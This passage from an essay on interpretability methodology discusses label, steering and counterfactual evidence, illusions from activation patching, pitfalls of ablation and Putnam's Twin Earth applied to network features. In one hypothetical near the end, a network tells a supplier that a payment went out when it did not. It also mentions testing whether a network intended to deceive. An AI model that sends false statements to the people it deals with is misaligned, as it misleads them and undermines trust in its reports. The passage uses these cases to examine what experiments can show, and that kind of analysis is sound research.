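- Does changing the activation change how often the network refuses? If so, it does that on the prompts tested, and perhaps not on new ones.
- On one particular prompt, where the network gave harmful help, would a certain change have made it refuse? An answer holds for that prompt only.

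A label based on the texts that activate a feature stays on the lowest rung, however well it predicts the feature's activity. Steering reaches the middle rung. According to Joshi and colleagues, it shows that a direction can be used to control behaviour, but not that the network itself uses that direction to represent the concept. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. This figure is rough because it depends on how strongly one interprets verbs like "encodes".

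They also say that questions on the highest rung are largely impossible to settle without specially controlled data. That is true of patients, who can't both take a drug and not take it, but it seems too pessimistic about networks, since a researcher can rerun the same network on the same prompt and change only one activation. She can't so directly test a vaguer claim, such as one about what the network would have written if it had not intended to deceive anyone, because nobody knows which activations to change. Joshi and colleagues leave open when copying activations between runs answers a question of this kind.

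Even a precise intervention can mislead. Imagine a layer with only two numbers. The first is 1 on texts about hearts and −1 on other texts, but the later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every text, although the later layers would write "heart" if it ever rose to 1. The interpreter suspects the direction halfway between the two. She takes a text that isn't about hearts, with the activation $(-1,0)$, and gives it the value along her direction that a heart text, with the activation $(1,0)$, would have:

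$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The network outputs "heart" because her experiment switched on a connection that is normally idle. She wrongly concludes that she has found the direction the network uses for hearts, though the network uses neither number on any real text. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this kind of illusion in 2023. Checking each number separately would have exposed it here, but a layer with thousands of dimensions has far more combinations to check.

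Ablation can mislead in the opposite way. If either of two features is enough to produce a refusal, removing one doesn't prevent it, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the removed feature. Steering results also often depend on the setup. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that it was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. Someone who tried only one setting could easily have reported that steering clearly worked or clearly failed.

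Finite evidence is a problem for interventions, as it is for labels. If two accounts of a feature predict the same result for every intervention a researcher has tried, she has to find another for which they predict different results, such as halving the vector for 5.

### What the causal map leaves out

Suppose a researcher knew every algorithm the network runs and the result of every possible intervention on every possible text. If Putnam is right, she still couldn't tell from this which liquid the "water" feature refers to, because the same facts would be true of the network trained on Twin Earth.

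The same thing can happen without a second planet. Suppose the colleague's network has identical conversations with two suppliers and sends both the same message, "Your payment went out this morning." Only one of the payments went out. Every activation and the effect of every intervention are the same in both cases. Experiments on the network might show whether it represents the payment as sent and whether it uses that representation in choosing what to write, but the colleague would have to check with the bank to learn which supplier received a false statement.
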